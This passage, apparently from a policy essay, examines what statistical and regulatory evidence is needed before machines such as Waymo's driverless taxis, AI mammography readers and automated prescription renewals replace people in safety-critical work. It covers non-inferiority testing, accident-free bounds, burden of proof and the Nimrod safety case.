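The solution is about 15.8 million departures for crews of two and 29.4 million for crews of three, which gives about 23 and 51 crew-related accidents. The width of the interval depends mainly on these two accident counts. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly the square root of 1/23 + 1/51, or 0.25, so the limits are found by dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 1.64.

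| Crew-related accident rate, crews of two divided by crews of three | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Per departure | 0.84 | 0.52 to 1.38 |
| Per flight hour | 1.65 | 1.0 to 2.7 |

These intervals are reconstructed from rounded rates, and the Task Force did not publish them. Per departure, crews of two might have had anywhere from half as many crew-related accidents as crews of three to 38 per cent more. Per hour, they might have had anywhere from about the same number to nearly three times as many. The lower limit of the hourly ratio is so close to 1 that whether the difference is statistically significant depends on rounding and the choice of test.

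The two ratios differ because crews of two flew much shorter flights, which raises their hourly rate even if the crews are equally good. Departures are therefore the fairer measure here, but hours would make more sense for a change that affects only the cruise, such as eMCO. Analysts should choose the measure of exposure before they see which side it favours.

### Testing for "not much worse"

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two options are equally safe and check whether the data refute this. In a *non-inferiority test*, they assume that the new option is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance. The new option passes only if the whole confidence interval for how much worse it is lies below that margin. With too little data, the new option fails this test, whereas the result of an ordinary test is "no significant difference". Medical researchers use non-inferiority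 tests when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one, and have begun to use them for AI that helps to read scans.

Measured per departure, the upper limit was 38 per cent, so crews of two would have passed with a margin of 50 per cent but failed with a margin of 25 per cent. Measured per hour, they would have failed even with a margin of 100 per cent, which allows a doubling.

The next table shows how many crew-related accidents a study would need in total. It assumes that the two kinds of crew are equally safe, that they split departures in the same proportions as in the 1970s, and that the study should have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

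| Margin | Accidents needed |
|---|---:|
| 10% worse | about 3,800 |
| 25% worse | about 690 |
| 50% worse | about 210 |
| 100% worse | about 72 |

With 74 accidents, the Task Force could expect to rule out a doubling of the risk, but not a much smaller increase. At 74 accidents a decade, it would have taken about five centuries to collect enough data to rule out a 10 per cent increase.

The size of the margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and statistics can only show the consequences of that judgement. In a drug trial, the margin has to be smaller than the old drug's benefit, or a useless new drug could pass. The same applies to a crew member. If the flight engineer prevented one in five of the accidents that two pilots alone would have had, removing him would raise the accident rate by 25 per cent. With a margin of 50 per cent, an airline could lose his entire contribution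 to safety and still pass.

A margin that sounds small can also allow many deaths. About 32,700 people died on American roads in 2013, so 10 per cent more would have meant nearly 3,300 additional deaths. Repeated use of the test can also let small losses in safety accumulate. If an industry changes its arrangements five times and each new arrangement is 10 per cent worse than the last, the final one is 61 per cent worse than the first, although each change was within the margin. Comparing every change with the original arrangement would prevent this.

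### What an accident-free record proves

If a new machine has had no accidents, its record puts an upper limit on its accident rate but does not show that the rate is zero.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in n units of exposure is e^(−rn), which falls as r rises. When none have been seen, the 95 per cent upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance is 5 per cent.

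e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.0 and r = 3/n

After 1,000 voyages without an accident, for instance, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. By the same rule, a machine must complete 3/r units of exposure without an accident to show that its accident rate per unit is below r.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent distance without an injury is only 3.9 million miles.

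If one death occurs, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a car with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the original test of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car that really is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to travel 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating that it was safer at all. A car that is 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion. They noted that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles. By their formula, the car that is 20 per cent safer would need about 5 billion to show that it was no more than 10 per cent worse than human drivers.

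*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, and it matters little when the calculation involves dozens of deaths. It matters much more for very safe cars. For a car 90 per cent safer than human drivers, the RAND formula gives about 70 million miles, but even driving that far without a death would not show that the car is as safe as they are.

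Another objection is that a hundred cars is an arbitrary number. A participant in a mailing-list discussion pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) replied that the RAND study was about how to justify letting such cars onto the roads in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 can show whether that decision was right, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

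### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Its record, from five American urban areas, is the strongest field evidence so far that a machine can do a safety-critical job better than the people who usually do it.

Waymo publishes rates and percentage reductions, from which the approximate number of crashes follows.

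| Crashes over 271 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

All three rows include crashes regardless of who was at fault. With 183 injury crashes, chance could shift the estimated reduction only within a range of about 79 to 85 per cent, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human figure used for comparison.

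To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo takes police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then increases the number of injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. Without that increase, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

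Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers also varies by city, from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates vary. Human drivers have an estimated 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56.

Waymo's employees did this analysis, and the company has an interest in the result. But they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. Their earlier studies also agree with the latest figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports 80 per cent fewer injury crashes in a comparison over the first 7.1 million miles.

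The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. IIHS went through the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than people and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there were few miles, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than people's.

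Even this check relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers it. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors, so Waymo's results are not evidence about driverless cars in general.

### Which person, and which machine?

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. Comparing Waymo with that average is a reasonable way to estimate what happens when its taxis replace a typical mile of traffic, but it is less useful for estimating what happens when they replace a sober professional. Waymo explains that it cannot compare its taxis with sober drivers or taxi drivers using public data, because nobody records how many miles those drivers cover.

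Insurance claims allow a partial comparison between automated and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. The quality of the car therefore explains little of the difference, though the study does not establish how much depends on the driver.

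Software that replaced airline pilots or ships' officers would have to beat a much harder benchmark. These pilots and officers must meet standards for training, examination and rest, and they work in crews. An 82 per cent improvement on the average motorist does not show how software would compare with them.

Waymo's cars also have some human support. When a car cannot interpret a situation, it can request information from a person in a remote office. The record is therefore evidence about the cars with that support. If the company cut the remote staff, it would need new evidence, just as a railway would if it removed a driver because the train had an automatic brake.

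### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national death rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of the RAND standard, and one or two would be consistent with the car being either much safer or somewhat more dangerous than a human driver.

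The wider category of serious injuries and deaths is more informative. Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if it can obtain a police report confirming the severity, so a few may be missing, but it would take many to change the conclusion.

That makes fewer deaths likely, since most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths. This is still an inference, because a machine could avoid the common kinds of serious crash but have a rare fault that kills several people at once, and three crashes are too few to reveal such a fault.

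### The freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

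Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May for similar reasons. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a June recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. Waymo made changes and resumed the rides from late July, but the regulator found that the cars kept entering such zones.

Waymo says that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its crash statistics, which exclude freeways in any case. The suspension therefore does not contradict the 82 per cent figure. It shows that a car can be much safer than people in ordinary city traffic and still mishandle an unusual situation that most drivers would recognise, in this case a closed road. Crash statistics would reveal this problem only after it had caused a crash.

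### What more miles cannot settle

All these calculations assume that the machine and its work will stay the same. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and cars make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, arguing that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting them would leave too few for statistics. Its argument about recent miles has some merit, since it drove more than a third of the total in the first half of 2026. Even at that pace, however, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. Any version that Waymo replaces sooner will never accumulate enough miles of its own to show much about deaths.

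The record in a new city can also be too short to show whether the cars prevent the most serious crashes. Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its analysis in June, and by the end of that month its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 55 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 7, a clear improvement. Human drivers would have had only about two crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had none. Waymo lists this as a 100 per cent reduction, but cars no safer than the local drivers would have had no such crashes about 15 per cent of the time. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, so the record does not show how safe they would be on country lanes or in snow.

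Machines also tend to fail together. A person who misreads a closed lane has no influence on drivers elsewhere, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, as three of them did at Burlingame. Those three entries into one work zone are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Shared software also makes disasters possible that crash rates from earlier driving would not predict. Waymo's cars have been in about 55 fewer serious crashes than people would have been, but one faulty software update that caused 55 serious crashes in a day would cancel that benefit.

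Engineers often try to guard against common faults by having separate teams write two or more versions of the same program. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion uses. But if 1 per cent of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both will fail together once in 10 million uses, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. To measure how often both versions fail together, engineers would have to run about as many tests as they had hoped to avoid by writing two versions.

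The two NASA researchers also ruled out testing for longer. Aviation engineers sometimes aim for no more than one accident in a billion hours. To demonstrate that by the zero-event rule, they would need 3 billion hours without an accident, which would take a thousand aircraft flying non-stop about 340 years. Models that predict future reliability from how quickly engineers find and fix faults did not avoid the problem either. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

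Littlewood and Strigini described the difficulty in terms of belief in a 1993 paper. How confident an engineer should be after testing depends heavily on how confident the engineer was before it. In an invented example, engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a new control system meets the one-in-a-billion target, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a design flaw that will cause an accident every 100,000 hours on average. After 2,000 hours of testing without an accident, the probability of the flaw should fall only to 9.8 per cent. After 500,000 hours in service without an accident, it should be below 0.1 per cent, but a system with the flaw would probably have killed passengers by then.

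Strigini compares the problem with certifying an airliner. Accident statistics show that most large types have been very safe, but a regulator certifying a new type needs to know whether it is an exception. The 737 MAX was one, and the excellent record of earlier 737s did not indicate this. Before a system enters service, regulators therefore have to rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked it. Such evidence is harder to supply for a machine that learned its behaviour from data.

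### Simulation and near misses

Simulation can produce many examples of rare situations. Engineers can run a simulated car through ten thousand closed work zones in an afternoon, varying the cones, light and traffic, and rerun every case after each software change. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing test driving with simulation, tests of selected scenarios and closely monitored pilot programs, though they expected some uncertainty to remain with any method.

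Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about deaths, which the real mileage cannot yet provide. But the sample contains only situations in which people had failed, so it leaves out those that people handle and software might not. Human-error figures for ships are misleading for the same reason. A simulation also contains only the hazards that somebody thought to include, and engineers have to check its results against real roads.

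Near misses add information because they are far more common than accidents. The 1981 Task Force had 282 reports of crews straying from their altitude, nearly four times the number of crew-related accidents. The reports showed a significant difference, but the accidents did not. However, using near misses to judge safety requires knowing how they relate to accidents. A machine that brakes late but reliably may have many near misses and few crashes, while one that never comes close to trouble until it fails completely will have few near misses and many crashes.

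Near misses, such as the work-zone incidents, are most useful for finding specific faults. Regulators acted on those incidents before anyone was hurt. To say whether the cars handled closed work zones worse than people do, regulators would also need to know how often human drivers enter them, and how often they notice the mistake and back out. Police records contain some of the resulting collisions, but hardly any of the cases where the driver recovers.

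## Who should have to prove what, and to which standard?

Deciding whether a machine is safe enough to replace a person requires first choosing the standard it must meet and who has to prove that it does. A demanding standard achieves little if nobody has to prove compliance, and requiring the maker to prove it can keep a machine out of service for years even when the standard is lenient.

### Standards of acceptable risk

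Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, an aircraft manufacturer can depart from an airworthiness requirement if other features compensate and provide an *equivalent level of safety*. This test compares a design with a written requirement rather than with an accident rate. It works well for an emergency exit or a warning light, because engineers know what the requirement was for, but less well for a second pilot, because no regulation lists everything a second pilot does.

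British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk *so far as is reasonably practicable*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law, explains it to new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not. An employer who wants to depart from recognised good practice, such as having two operators in a control room, must show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. The rule's weakness is that it depends on judgement, since HSE (2025) requires the disproportion to be gross in every case but does not define "gross".

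Ordinary *cost-benefit analysis* converts costs and benefits to money and supports a precaution only if it is worth more than it costs. The federal estimate for positive train control used this method and put the cost at about 20 times the safety benefit. The method's weakness is that savings for one group can cancel out deaths in another.

France requires an automated road transport system to be at least as safe overall as what already exists or as comparable systems (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME). The *Guide d'application principe « GAME »* (2025) from STRMTG, the French agency that oversees the safety of ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to show this. Designers can make up for a weakness in one part with a gain in another, or with an operating rule such as stricter maintenance. They can't count lives saved when travellers switch from their cars to the new service.

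The French result depends heavily on the system chosen for comparison. That system must have run for at least two years with good results, and it should normally be another automated road system. After the first few approvals, a new system may therefore only have to match an earlier automated system rather than a human driver, and small losses of safety could accumulate. The guide reduces this danger by requiring designers to consider newer technical standards and operating experience.

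One of two aims in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a *net reduction in harm*, meaning that roads should be safer with automated vehicles than without them. Unlike the French rule, this aim counts the lives saved when people stop driving themselves. It should also count any deaths added when people switch to automated vehicles from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. Total harm can fall even as one group becomes less safe, so the government has drafted a principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

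The Act's other aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. But in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the draft principles, the government acknowledges that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of this standard. It rejects a numerical target because the first fleets will be too small to give significant results, and instead proposes to test behaviour such as anticipating hazards and obeying temporary restrictions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final British principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

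Under the British draft, any comparison with human drivers should also use data on people who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, although nobody records how far such drivers travel. Judging cars by their behaviour can lead to a different conclusion from judging them by their results. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than people do, but driving into closed work zones would count against them under the draft principle on obeying roadworks.

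### How one system can pass and fail

Suppose that 80 passengers and 20 pedestrians would die in accidents involving a country's taxis over the next ten years. Automating the taxis would halve total deaths to 50, but pedestrian deaths would rise to 30. If careful and competent people drove the taxis, there would be 40 deaths. An extra sensor on the automated taxis would prevent 10 of the pedestrian deaths and cost £30 million, and analysts value each death prevented at £2 million.

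| | Automated taxis | Automated taxis with the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of passengers and pedestrians | 20 + 30 = 50 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Net reduction in harm | Pass | Pass |
| At least as safe overall | Pass | Pass |
| At least as safe for each group | Fail | Pass |
| As safe as careful and competent drivers | Fail | Pass |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Probably fail | Pass, if nothing more is practicable |
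| Cost-benefit analysis | Does not require the sensor | Sensor costs more than its benefit |

The sensor would cost £30 million and provide £20 million of benefit, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British workplace rule, the operator would still have to fit the sensor unless the operator could show that a cost of one and a half times the benefit was grossly disproportionate. The French rule refers to the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties, and its wording doesn't make clear whether fewer passenger deaths can offset more pedestrian deaths.

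Cost-benefit analysis can even favour a system that kills more people. If automation costs £150 million and saves £200 million in wages, the remaining £50 million outweighs up to 25 additional deaths, valued at £2 million each. Taxis involved in 120 deaths would pass this test. An operator that could choose its standard after seeing these figures could always choose one that didn't require it to buy the sensor.

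### Who supplies the evidence

The burden of proof determines who pays for evidence, who can examine the design, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. All three depend on when the law intervenes. In this table, the promoter is the company that wants to introduce the machine.

| | Who supplies evidence | Who examines the design | If evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The promoter | The regulator, before the public is exposed | The machine stays out of service |
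| Staged permission | The promoter, partly from limited service | The regulator, at each stage | Use does not expand |
| Liability afterwards | Usually the injured person or a prosecutor | Investigators and courts, after an accident | Use usually continues |

Aircraft certification is the standard example of approval before use. The manufacturer submits the design, calculations and test reports, and must let the FAA make any inspections or tests the agency needs. If the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine, the flight tests must include at least 300 hours of operation. Completing 300 hours without an accident shows only that the accident rate is probably below one per 100 hours. Approval therefore depends mostly on engineering evidence, and on the manufacturer disclosing it openly, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS.

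Staged permission lets a company start small and expand as its record grows. Britain plans to approve a vehicle's technical safety, then authorise it to drive itself, then monitor it in use. The new code for autonomous ships allows provisional certificates. Staged permission produces evidence from real operation while few people are exposed to the risk. It also requires a regulator willing to reverse a decision, as California's did with Waymo's freeway rides. Reversal becomes harder once the operator has dismissed the drivers it would need to go back.

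Liability lets companies introduce machines quickly, and gives them a reason to be careful if they can afford to pay for the harm they cause. Its weakness is that a claimant has to connect a particular accident with the absence of the person the machine replaced. Investigators of airline accidents in the 1970s had not considered crew size, so a passenger's family would have found little in their files to support a claim.

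When an employer is prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable, section 40 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof* (1975) records that when an MP asked for the prosecution to carry this burden instead, the minister, Harold Walker, replied that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their legal duty. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof* reports that a 2002 Court of Appeal ruling appears to have settled conflicting decisions about the section.

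The default matters most when nobody can tell which arrangement is safer. Inconclusive evidence favored two-pilot jets in 1981 because they were already flying, but in 2025 it kept extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) out of service.

### What a strict burden costs

Under a strict burden of proof, the promoter must show that the machine meets the standard before it is used, and inconclusive evidence counts against the machine. The best-known objection is that people die while regulators wait. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths under different rules for releasing driverless cars.

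Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios comparing the early release of self-driving cars with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the short term in most. In one example, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they do 80 per cent of the country's driving. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, drivers adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

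Few of those lives depend on the first cars being slightly safer. If such cars did 5 per cent of American driving and were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about 185 of roughly 37,000 deaths a year, and they would add about as many if they were 10 per cent more dangerous. The argument depends much more on early sales making later cars safer, as developers use data from the road to improve them. Kalra and Groves thought small test fleets would improve too slowly. But Waymo has greatly reduced injury crashes by expanding city by city, without selling cars to the public, so wide early release is not the only way to make the cars safer.

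The model also assumes that regulators know the cars are 10 per cent safer. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached such a threshold, and Kalra and Paddock had already found that test driving alone could not establish this before release. Groves worried about public reaction, warning in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that early deaths might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and said that this had not influenced the work.

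Even if the argument is right about cars, it is much weaker for jobs that people already do very safely. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that waiting another year for eMCO can't cause many deaths. Delay does serious harm where the machine would reduce a demonstrated need.

Another objection is that people never had to pass such a test. Kalra pointed out that new drivers face "a fairly low threshold of performance" because they need time on the road to improve. The Civil Aeronautics Board also required flight engineers in 1948 without having shown a need for them. Defenders of a strict burden can reply that existing arrangements have since built up a record over millions of flights or billions of miles, and a new machine has none. A learner's mistakes also endanger only the people near one car, while a software fault can affect a whole fleet. But a crew's good record does not show that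 every member is necessary, so the record is a better defence of the whole crew than of any one job.

People whose jobs or products are threatened can misuse a strict burden of proof by demanding evidence that nobody could collect. If the Air Line Pilots Association had insisted in 1981 on ruling out a 10 per cent increase in crew-related accidents, collecting the data would have taken centuries. A large developer might support an expensive test because smaller rivals couldn't afford it. Regulators can make such misuse harder by fixing the standard, the margin and the acceptable kinds of evidence before anyone applies. That also stops the promoter from choosing an easier standard after seeing the results.

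### Why the promoter should carry it

Whoever promotes a machine usually knows the most about it. If the rule had been to allow eMCO unless someone showed it was dangerous, the manufacturers would have benefited from withholding details of its safeguards.

However, the promoter may know very little about the person the automation would replace. Airlines and shipowners can find out how often their crews prevent accidents more easily than a software company can. It would be unfair to make a developer match a record that nobody kept, so regulators would have to make the companies that run the existing service collect this evidence. When the company that runs the service also wants to remove the crew, regulators can reasonably make it supply evidence about both the crew and the automation.

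Automating a safety-critical role often puts people at risk who had no say in the decision. When a haulage company replaces its drivers, pedestrians face a risk they never agreed to and get none of the wage savings. Supporters of faster adoption reply that delay also harms people outside the company, such as pedestrians killed by drunk drivers in the meantime. Both harms are real, but the company keeps the savings and pays for only part of the harm from any extra accidents.

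Removing people by mistake is also harder to correct than keeping them too long. A regulator can still approve a machine a year late, but an airline that has stopped training flight engineers and bought aircraft with no seat for them can't bring them back in a year. A company can make automation easier to reverse by removing one post at a time, as the operators of Norway's autonomous ships have done, or by keeping some trained staff in reserve. However, reserves cost money, and any deaths while automation is delayed can't be reversed either.

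The case for a strict burden of proof is strongest where people already do a job very safely, outsiders bear the risk, and the post would be hard to restore, as with an airline's second pilot. It is weaker for a device that leaves the crew in place, such as a terrain warning, and for ordinary driving, where the existing death toll is high.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A promoter without enough accident statistics may instead offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a crewless ferry, the main claim might be that it avoids collisions at least as reliably as a crewed one. The promoter would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the ferry detects small boats in fog and that it can stop if its steering fails, and support each with tests or calculations. Critics can then challenge a particular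 step. But the promoter usually writes the argument after deciding what to do, so it has a reason to look for evidence that supports its decision.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of reconnaissance aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a proper safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

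The Nimrod had a safety case, completed 18 months before the fire. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. According to the Haddon-Cave review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The hazard from the hot duct was among them. BAE gave the impression at handover meetings that it had finished the job. The Ministry of Defence team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

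Haddon-Cave traced the flaws in the Nimrod's safety case to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The long record was evidence of safety, but it could not rule out a rare accident, and engineers had since added a second hot-air duct in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call".

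In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that military safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's, tended to be written to show that equipment was safe instead of to find out what might make it unsafe. Consultants often wrote them without having seen the equipment, and auditors checked the process but not the argument. An inquiry into a London rail crash had heard similar complaints several years before the Nimrod fire.

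Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and having the armed forces or their regulator write them instead of contractors. Writing them in-house makes sense because those staff know the equipment, but a company's own staff may want approval as much as a contractor does. QinetiQ's nominal independence was not enough. Someone also has to look for reasons to reject the case, and must be able to do so without losing the next contract.

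He also wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to have a major part in writing the case. Very few of the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had known that the aircraft had one. Before removing the officers from the ferry, the company would need to ask them what steering failures, fires and near-collisions they had dealt with, and it would have to show what the crewless ferry would do in each.

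## On what evidence are AI systems taking over safety-critical work?

Hospitals, state regulators and technology companies are giving AI systems work in which a mistake can injure someone. Driverless taxis have the longest record in service, but the amount of evidence varies widely between kinds of work.

| Work | Main motives | What people still do | Evidence before wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
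| Reading mammograms in Sweden | Missed cancers, radiologists' workload | At least one radiologist reads every scan | Randomised trial |
| Renewing prescriptions in Utah | Too few doctors, missed medication, cost | Doctors review every renewal at first, and later a sample | Company study of a different task, then a staged pilot |
| Reviewing product risks at Meta | Speed, consistency | Staff assess new or complex risks and audit other decisions | Internal; press reports gave no error rates |

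### Breast screening in Sweden

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, gives two reasons for adding AI. The first, that radiologists still miss some cancers, is a demonstrated need. The second is a shortage of radiologists for a workload that is about to grow.

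*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. For half the women, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. For the other half, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

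The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The trial had a non-inferiority design with a margin of 20 per cent.

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
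| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The method therefore stayed within the allowed margin, although it would have failed with a margin of 15 per cent. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the reduction could easily be due to chance. The difference in the share of cancers found at screening, however, was statistically significant.

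Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become apparent within two years. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

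The panel also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Removing the second reader from every scan would save 50 per cent, so the Swedish method achieved most of that saving while keeping two readers for the scans that looked riskiest. The trial is strong evidence for removing the second reader from most scans, but because a radiologist still read every scan, it provides no direct evidence for removing both readers.

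The researchers also checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women showed detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The researchers presented this as evidence that detection had not declined, and postponed assessing interval cancers until they had enough follow-up.

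### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, an AI agent made by Doctronic decides whether to recommend renewing a prescription. Patients prove who they are, photograph the old label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The agent checks a prescription database, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

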